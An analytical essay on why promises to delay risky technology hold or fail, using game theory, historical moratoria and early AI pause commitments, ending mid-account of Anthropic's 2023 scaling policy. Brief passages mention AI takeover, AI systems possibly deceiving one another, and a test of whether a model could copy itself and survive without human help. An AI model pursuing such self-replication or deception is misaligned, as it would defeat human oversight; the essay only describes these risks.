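The usual example of commitment comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that such restrictions could also be used against an opponent. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has less reason to hope that it will.

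The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, lists reasons people restrict their own future choices, including passion, changes in preferences and time inconsistency. They do this by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying access to it, or avoiding knowledge of it.

Elster once saw constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself in this way. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says he changed his mind under the influence of the historian Jens Arup Seip, who wrote, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He notes that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

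The same suspicion applies to proposals for waiting. A country that has fallen behind in AI might favour a pause because it stops the leader, and a country with the only working moon base might favour a ban on new ones. The objection is harder to avoid across generations. The people who start a 10,000-year reflection will be bound by it for a few decades, and everyone bound by it later will have had no say. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why the American constitution, a framework ratified two centuries ago, should have such power over people now.

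In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one who later begs them to untie him. Ulysses knew about the Sirens in advance, so his crew had good reason to trust the earlier order. But a long reflection is supposed to change people's minds. A later generation that wanted to end it early might have given in to temptation or might have found the answer, and it would probably claim to have found the answer either way.

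### When the winner keeps the prize

Rivals can keep promises to each other without a court to enforce them if they will meet again. Suppose two powers must each decide every year whether to hold back from some irreversible step. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3 that year. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither holds back, each gets 1.

Each power could adopt the rule of holding back until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Holding back forever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good whenever

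3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and defection only 14, so the threat of lost cooperation easily outweighs one good year.

Now suppose a successful defector keeps the 5 forever because it has gained permanent control of the best resources or of its rival. At the same discount factor, success is worth 50, while failure starts a permanent contest worth 10. If *p* is the chance of success, defecting is worth 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 30 whenever *p* exceeds one half.

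The threat that protected the first agreement no longer works, because nobody could carry it out after a successful defection. Defectors can now be punished only if they fail, and even leaving them with nothing would raise the chance of success they need only from 50% to 60%. Patience doesn't help either, because all the payoffs last forever and a higher discount factor multiplies them equally, leaving the threshold at 50%.

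Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, they can't rely on an agreement to leave each other alone. Strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, don't help because a player who has been killed can't retaliate.

Fear of the other side makes defection even more attractive. Suppose that each year a power waits, its rival might move first, win, and leave it with nothing. Waiting is then worth less, so the power may gamble on a lower chance of success than it would otherwise accept.

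| Yearly chance that the rival moves first and wins | Value of waiting | Chance of success above which defection pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 50% |
| 1% | 27.5 | 44% |
| 5% | 20.7 | 27% |
| 10% | 15.8 | 14% |
| 20% | 10.7 | 2% |

If the yearly danger is 20%, almost any attempt is better than waiting. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's fear of being second adds to the other's. Schelling described such a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Powell later argued that it doesn't arise between rational adversaries. Fearon notes the dispute without settling it.

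Fearon works out when the advantage of attacking first rules out any stable agreement. Suppose two states are dividing a territory worth 1. Whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning it, and war costs each side 0.15. Attacking first is worth 0.55, so each state needs at least that much to keep the peace, and those shares would add up to more than the whole territory. Both would do better with half each than with a war that either was equally likely to start, but neither could trust the other to settle for half. If war cost each side 0.25, attacking first would be worth only 0.45, and an equal division would hold.

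He doubts that many wars have begun for this reason alone. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not conclude that someone would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer agreements that both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle. The permanent-prize game probably exaggerates the danger too, since real governments can rarely be sure that a victory will last.

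### When one side is falling behind

Even if neither side can gain by surprise, a change in their relative power can lead one of them to stop waiting. In a simple example, two blocs, the Leader and the Challenger, share resources worth 1 unit a year. The Leader would have a 60% chance of winning a confrontation today, but only a 20% chance from next year onwards. The winner would take all the resources, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of them.

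At a discount factor of 0.9, the Leader can expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 from fighting now. If it waits, the most the Challenger can offer is all of this year's resources, worth 1. From next year the Challenger could secure 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves the Leader at most 0.36 a year, worth 3.24 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.24 to the Leader, so it attacks.

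The Challenger would promise to share everything equally forever, because that would be worth 5 to each side, while a war today would give the Challenger only 3.2. But both sides know that next year it will be able to insist on 64% instead of 50%, so war happens even though they agree completely about their strength and neither has hidden anything. Fearon emphasizes that a declining state attacks here because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

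Powell shows that the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In this example, if the blocs care enough about the future, the Leader attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points in a single step. A fall of 40 points spread evenly over ten years doesn't have to cause a war, because the Challenger can compensate the Leader a little at each step. If an intelligence explosion compressed a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a shift that diplomats could have handled over a generation might happen too quickly for gradual compensation.

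Pausing AI development doesn't stop the shift in power. A country two years ahead might agree to a ten-year pause and find that its rivals had caught up by the end, through spying, faster chip production or ordinary research. If it expected this, it would demand something in return that its rivals could not take back later. Without a pause, its rivals expect to fall behind and may be tempted to sabotage its work before it finishes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this case and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. This conclusion comes from argument rather than data, and it depends on governments believing that the winner would be dominant.

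The concessions a country makes to join an agreement can also change the balance of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967, where territory was itself a source of military strength. Concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance only slightly. The danger comes from a single concession that changes it a great deal, such as surrendering a mountain pass or, perhaps, a country's entire stock of advanced chips.

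### When many people could end the wait

A global delay would need more than two participants. If ten actors could each end it, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year, the chance that the delay lasts 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If each actor's yearly chance is 0.1%, the delay still has a 39% chance of failing within 50 years.

| Actors able to end the delay | 1% a year each | 0.1% a year each | 0.01% a year each |
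|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 39% |

To keep the total risk below 10% over 50 years, each of the ten would have to defect less often than about once in 4,700 years. Over the 10,000 years that MacAskill first proposed, the limit is about once in 950,000 years.

These numbers are too pessimistic if the same crises tempt all ten actors, because one shared crisis gives the delay fewer chances to fail than ten separate ones would. The delay might also survive a defection if the other actors could stop the defector. But the number of actors may grow as technology becomes cheaper, and by the end of a delay a hundred companies might be able to take a step that only two governments could take at the start.

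A promise to wait can fail even if none of the actors is selfish. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person judges, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If anyone who thinks it beneficial goes ahead, the most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group.

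For example, suppose ending the wait is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one actor does so is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten. Adding actors makes the mistake more likely even if they are all careful and honest, provided that each acts alone.

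The curse also works in reverse. Requiring everyone's consent to end the wait would prevent an impatient actor from ending it too early, but it could also let a single overly cautious actor prolong it after the others had rightly decided to end it.

### Racing at the expense of safety

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a related problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. If the winner's level of care is *s*, the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

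In the model, how much a team minds losing depends on enmity, *e*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*, the follower can overtake only by being less careful than the leader by at least *g*. If the leader's level of care is *s* and the enmity between the teams is *e*, the follower gets about *s* − *g* by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. It therefore prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than *g* / *e*, so the leader can't be more careful than that and stay ahead. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's care is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. At the same gap,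 full enmity raises the risk to 80%, while an enmity of 0.2 or less lets the leader be completely careful and still win.

The full model allows more teams, and extra teams can increase the danger. Better information about everyone's skill can also increase it, because a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are may not realize how much safety it would have to give up to beat them.

The formula also suggests that a pause could backfire if rivals use it to catch up. If the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, the risk at an enmity of 0.4 rises from 50% to 87.5% when the race resumes. A pause could still be worthwhile if researchers used it to make the technology safer or if relations between the teams improved. But the model describes a single race with simple choices, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not fit it to actual companies or governments.

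### When both sides fear the race itself

Defection is tempting in all of these games, but it may not be in reality. If a government believes that racing will probably destroy everyone, it has no reason to race against a rival that holds back. The contest is then an assurance game, often called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

The earlier yearly payoffs were 3 for mutual restraint, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for defecting together. If any race also has a probability *k* of ending in a catastrophe worth 0, defecting alone is worth 5(1 − *k*), which is less than 3 once *k* is above 40%. Someone who holds back while the other side races still gets nothing, so restraint requires some trust. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. At an 80% risk, that threshold falls to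 about 9%.

An agreement of this kind wouldn't need much enforcement, because neither side would gain by breaking it. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two or three states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. Persuading governments that the danger is real might therefore do more to delay dangerous AI than designing penalties.

Both sides have to believe the risk is high enough, however. A government that puts the risk at 10% still values defecting alone at 4.5, above the 3 it gets from restraint, and its rival may not know its estimate. With many actors, the unilateralist's curse returns, because the actor with the lowest estimate of the risk decides for everyone.

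The assurance game also fits a pause on dangerous AI much better than it fits the long reflection. In Ord's plan, humanity reflects only after it has brought existential risk under control. By then, an early move to settle the galaxy might be quite safe for whoever made it. Shared fear could keep the parties waiting while the technology was dangerous, then disappear just as the reflection was supposed to begin. The parties would then be competing for a permanent prize.

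### Whether humanity will choose its future

If nobody can keep a promise to wait, competition could take the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, even without a war or a dictator. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI calls this an evolutionary future. It could be good or bad. A future that the main powers reached by compromise would count as chosen, even if it fully satisfied none of them.

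Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody decided it. A band that had promised to wait and think about farming would probably have lost its land to one that hadn't.

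He imagines similar changes among digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Those that worked hardest might multiply fastest and over time lose any trait that didn't help them compete, possibly including consciousness. People might later gain the power to stop the process, but by then it would have changed the values of whoever was deciding.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that people could ignore their competitors, as the hunter-gatherers of the remote Andaman Islands could before farmers had ships able to reach them. He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these, which gives a lower bound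 on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He doesn't give his own estimate. Factors of 60%, 60% and 50% would give a probability of at least 18%. For three equal factors to bring that bound below 1%, each would have to be below about 22%, so each safeguard would need nearly an 80% chance of existing if the ones before it failed. The total probability also has to be reduced to allow for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first.

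The bound depends on one of the three conditions being necessary. Competition might also be weaker than Assadi fears. He observes that countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. But he suspects that rapid change and unusual wealth have temporarily freed people from competition. If technology stopped advancing and populations grew until most people were poor again, the most competitive institutions would have more time to spread, and people would have fewer resources to spend on anything else.

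Coordination might also become easier. Richer people may have less to gain from conflict, and their moral views may converge as they learn more. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because the workings of these systems may be nearly as opaque to them as human brains are to people, and future technology may help deception as much as honesty.

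Assadi is also cautious about trying to prevent an evolutionary future. If competition has shaped history more than decisions have, a decision to stop it is less likely to succeed. A world government would have the best chance of enforcing such a decision, but it could also become the lasting tyranny that Caplan fears. Assadi suggests that coordination among separate powers may be the better option, although it relies most heavily on promises that each power may later have reason to break.

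## How earlier moratoria held up

Governments and scientists have promised several times to hold back from steps that would be hard to undo. Some of these promises lasted decades and others months. Five of them, on nuclear tests, recombinant DNA, Antarctica, the deep seabed and mirror bacteria, show how much the durability of a promise depends on what someone could gain by breaking it.

### Nuclear tests

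In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The three countries signed nothing, and Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* calls the arrangement an informal moratorium. It covered every country that had nuclear weapons at the time, but not France, which exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

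A country that resumed testing could develop warheads its rivals couldn't, and many officials wanted to resume. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. After that, the moratorium lasted mainly because neither side wanted to be the one to end it.

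Large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect from abroad, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, they suggested 20 on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says the Soviet government was so reluctant because it had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, and inspectors sent to verify a test ban might have found out.

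The nuclear test moratorium had no end date and was supposed to last until there was a treaty. But the talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and stalled again over inspections the following spring. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded dozens of bombs that autumn, one with a yield of about 50 megatons. The United States began testing underground two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The moratorium had banned explosions but not preparations for them, so the side that prepared first gained a lead of almost eight months. That lead was temporary, and the other side could still retaliate by testing too.

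In the month the moratorium ended, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban that would cover only atmospheric tests and require no inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Moscow refused and said it would accept only a comprehensive ban. Less than two years later, after the new tests had spread fallout and alarmed the public, the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which was much like the proposal Moscow had rejected. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. The treaty has no expiry date, but a party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

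The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and none of them has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. France and China never joined, and they continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. More than half of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty, nearly all of them underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons, which is probably a large part of why its parties could keep it.

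### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. One early plan was to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

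Several of the letter's eleven signatories had helped invent the technique. The signatories admitted they were worried about potential dangers, not demonstrated ones, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists who agreed to wait therefore knew roughly when they could argue for starting again.

A biologist who ignored the letter might have made a discovery first, but could hardly have taken credit for it without publishing, which would have revealed the breach. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that the moratorium was "universally observed". Since nobody inspected laboratories, it is safer to say that no breach is known.

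The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with recommendations that most research resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned these into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited several kinds of experiment. They applied to researchers with NIH funding but not to private companies. NIH relaxed them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than people had feared.

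Commercial interest was already growing during the pause. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a team in San Francisco racing to clone the gene for rat insulin used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. One breach is weak evidence of a trend, but it happened when a fast result was much more valuable than in 1974.

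### Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own. Each country had a reason to build bases and send expeditions, because a longer record of occupation might strengthen its case.

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, removed much of the reason to compete for territory by building bases. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support, weaken or create a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. No government had to give up its claim or recognize anyone else's. A country that builds twenty bases has the same legal position as it did in 1961, when the treaty came into force, so it loses no legal ground by letting others build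 more.

The treaty also lets its leading members send observers to any station at any time and fly over the whole continent. The Soviet Union accepted this during its long dispute about inspecting nuclear tests. It had little to hide in Antarctica, and inspectors there could not count its missiles.

The Antarctic Treaty doesn't mention mining. In 1988 its members negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. Instead, the members signed the Madrid Protocol in 1991, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in 1998.

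This ban has no expiry date, although people often describe it as expiring in 2048. Until then, it can be changed only if the treaty's voting members agree unanimously. From 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review it. A majority of the parties would have to support an amendment, including at least 20 of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. Three-quarters of the voting members would then have to ratify it, including all 26 of those countries. Even then, the ban could end only if a binding system for regulating mining was in force. These rules make change very difficult, but a country determined to mine could still leave the protocol on two years' notice if an amendment was approved but failed to take effect within three years.

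Antarctica's freeze on territorial claims and its mining ban have both held. But mining there would mean working under ice that is often kilometres thick, far from any port. Nobody has shown that it would be profitable, so governments have never had to give up large profits to comply.

### The deep seabed

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the Pacific floor. They grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so the habitat they provide is irreplaceable on a human timescale. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, seabed minerals outside national waters belong to humanity as a whole, and companies need a licence from the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has issued licences to explore but has spent years negotiating the rules for commercial mining. Many governments want to keep the resulting delay, although they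 never agreed on a formal moratorium.

A 1994 agreement lets any member press for an end to the moratorium. If a member announces that a company it sponsors intends to apply for a mining licence, the Authority has two years to finish its rules. If it misses that deadline, it must still consider the application and, on one reading, provisionally approve it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used this provision in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The Authority missed the July 2023 deadline, and members disagreed about what should happen next.

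The company then turned to the United States, which has never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Officials are using a 1980 American law that treats such mining as a freedom of the high seas. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that The Metals Company turned to this law to bypass the stalled talks at the Authority, which still had no mining rules in May 2026.

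The company's first American application, in April 2025, was for a mining area of about 25,000 square kilometres. Its new application covers about 65,000, according to its own announcement in Marine Technology News, *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). In November 2026 it was still waiting for a permit but expected a decision by mid-December. Its shares rose by 13% on the morning it gave that date, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

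Meanwhile the American government has begun to lease the seabed in its own waters, where it doesn't need the Authority's permission. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. People who live near the proposed sites have had little power to stop these leases. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that Guam banned mining within three miles of its shore, but the ban has no effect on the federal waters beyond. It also reports that officials received more than 60,000 comments against leasing near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, then proposed a sale off the Northern Marianas anyway.

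In September 2026 conservation groups sued over one of the company's applications to explore in international waters. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) accuses officials of withholding documents that the public had a right to see. The suit might slow the permit, but it rests on American procedural law, which Congress can change.

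Mining is easy to detect, because a ship can't hide and the company announces each step to its shareholders. But the Authority has no power over a government that never joined it. Other countries could refuse to buy the metals or to recognize the company's title to them, but they would have to be willing to quarrel with the United States.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, but several research groups once hoped to.

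In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, asked everyone to stop trying. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that immune systems, viruses and predators might fail to recognize a mirror bacterium, because they identify their targets partly by shape. It could then spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. The group called its analysis uncertain, and most of its members had been sceptical at first. They found no countermeasure likely to stop the spread, and thought people could easily remove any safeguards built into the organism.

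They proposed that nobody create mirror organisms or fund attempts to do so, and that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Research on individual mirror molecules would continue, because the body breaks them down slowly and they may make good drugs. The proposal has no end date and would lapse only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, so those who want to go ahead have to make the case.

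Scientists would gain little by defecting, since they can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. But some people might try to create mirror life anyway. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a RAND study, mentions people who reject the warnings, trust their own ability to control the risk, or want a weapon. According to the study, there would probably be few reliable early signs of such an attempt, and by the time someone first succeeded, it might be too late to contain the result.

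Researchers have so far pulled back from trying to create mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European bodies funded related work. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that researchers have since reduced or abandoned these projects, and that several American funders have said they won't support the creation of mirror life. Britain's main public funder did less, adding the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium.

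The strongest commitment came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for a class of dangerous experiments. A footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms among them. Researchers who fail to recognize and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funds to adopt similar controls, and stopping privately funded work would, according to the policy, take new legislation.

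In September 2026, scientists and officials met in Singapore to discuss what else to do. The hosts' Straits Times commentary, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, points out that no binding global ban exists and that scientists still disagree about how early in the research to set a limit. A mirror ribosome, for instance, would make mirror proteins and could simplify drug production, but it would also bring scientists much closer to creating a mirror cell.

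In February 2026, Ireland found no formal moratorium on building mirror bacteria, whereas an opinion column in Mint, *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, says that the moratorium has held. Both descriptions are reasonable, because nobody has signed a binding promise not to build one, and the signatories know of nobody who is trying. But Ireland estimates that it will be 10 to 30 years before anyone could succeed, so nobody has yet been in a position to gain by breaking the moratorium.

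### Comparing the five

The table separates the test moratorium from the treaty that followed it, and the freeze on Antarctic claims from the mining ban.

| Delay | Who held back | Gain from defecting | Could others detect it? | What would end it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Three nuclear powers | New warheads and a lead of some months | Yes in the air, not always underground | A treaty, with no deadline | Collapsed after 34 months |
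| Test ban treaty, 1963 | The same three, then many others | Small, since underground tests stayed legal | Yes, from abroad | Withdrawal on three months' notice | Its three founders have kept it for 63 years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists worldwide | Priority in publishing | Yes, on publication | A conference within months | Held for 7 months, then gave way to rules |
| Antarctic claims, 1959 | Twelve countries at first | Almost none | Yes, by open inspection | Amendment or withdrawal | In force for 65 years |
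| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Treaty members | Probably none at present | Yes | A very demanding vote, even after 2048 | In force for 28 years |
| Deep-sea mining | Members of the Authority, not the US | Metals and a first claim to the best sites | Yes, easily | Completed rules, or one member's two-year notice | Weakening, with a US permit pending |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists and some funders | Scientific fame, perhaps a weapon | Often not | Strong evidence of safety | No known breach, but success is years away |

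The delays that lasted required people to give up little. Countries that joined the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty kept testing weapons underground, and those that froze their Antarctic claims kept the claims. Biologists gave up a few experiments for a few months. The moratorium on nuclear testing required more, and it collapsed. The delay on seabed mining is weakening now that a company and a government both see something to gain from ending it.

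Ease of detection doesn't distinguish the moratoria that held from those that failed. Nobody could miss a seabed mining operation or a 50-megaton explosion, but detection helps only if somebody is willing and able to respond. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 held even though nobody inspected their laboratories.

The rule for what happens when members disagree may matter more. In Antarctica, disagreement leaves the mining ban in place. At the Seabed Authority, one member's notice triggers a deadline, and continued disagreement then strengthens the case for mining. The comparison is imperfect because seabed nodules are also more attractive to miners than anything under the Antarctic ice. The Madrid Protocol's rules might fail too if a company found a cheap way to mine in Antarctica.

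The Mint column offers five conditions to explain why scientists gave up mirror life: they agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had arrived, the field was small, no state had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers were willing to stop. It suggests that the pause needed all five. The older cases show that restraint doesn't always require all five. Biologists in 1974 disagreed about the danger, and Stanford applied for its patent during the pause. Seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica before they froze their claims. The five conditions probably still make restraint easier.

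### Short delays and low stakes

A short moratorium may survive even if it is fragile. If a moratorium has a 2% chance of collapsing each month, it has an 87% chance of lasting seven months, as the DNA pause did, but only a 50% chance of lasting 34 months, as the test moratorium did. The two could therefore have had different outcomes even if they were equally fragile, so the success of the DNA pause is weak evidence that its designers had found a good method.

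That explanation doesn't work for Antarctica. At the same monthly risk, the claims freeze would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 65 years, so the real risk must have been much lower. Article IV and the cold may both have helped. Even this record is weak evidence about very long delays, since an agreement with a 1% chance of failing each year would more likely than not last 65 years.

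Five well-known cases are also a biased sample. Governments tend to sign agreements to hold back when they give up little by doing so, and historians can't study moratoria that nobody managed to negotiate. Including other cases would make the record look worse. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, although leading scientists had called such a step irresponsible. Some successes may also have been largely forgotten because researchers quietly dropped an idea before it became famous. With so few cases and so many differences between them, nobody can work out how much each condition contributed.

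None of the five moratoria comes close to a binding worldwide delay of the most valuable technology. Mirror life offers almost no legitimate benefits. The DNA pause covered a young technique with few practitioners and no products. Antarctic minerals have never earned anyone a profit, and seabed nodules contain metals that miners can also get on land. The test moratorium is the nearest comparison, because it restrained rival great powers in a field they thought vital to their survival. Yet all three governments already had working bombs and gave up only the chance to improve them, and the moratorium still lasted less than three years.

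High stakes could also make people more willing to enforce a delay. Few governments would risk a serious conflict with the United States over seabed nodules, but they might over something they expected to kill their citizens. The scientists who were trying to create mirror life stopped without any treaty or penalty, because they had come to fear it. Their example is less relevant to a technology that its developers believe they can make safe, or to a long reflection that begins after the gravest dangers have passed.

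## How AI companies and governments have tried to bind themselves

None of the older moratoria restrained a technology as profitable as AI has become. Since 2023 the companies that build it, and more recently the American and Chinese governments, have promised various kinds of restraint. We can judge these promises by what they limited, who could check them, what their makers gave up to keep them and what ended them.

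### A request to others and a promise about oneself

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. No leading company paused, and no government required it to. Most of the signatories weren't training such systems, so they gave up little by signing. Elon Musk, who signed, announced his own AI company that July.

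The signatories wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. They also asked whether people should build minds that might one day replace humans, and objected to leaving that choice to unelected technology executives. This makes the letter closer to the long reflection than anything AI companies have promised since, although six months is far shorter than the centuries Ord has in mind.

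That September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a condition for pausing instead of a date in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. "Scaling" meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

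Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no significant risk of catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

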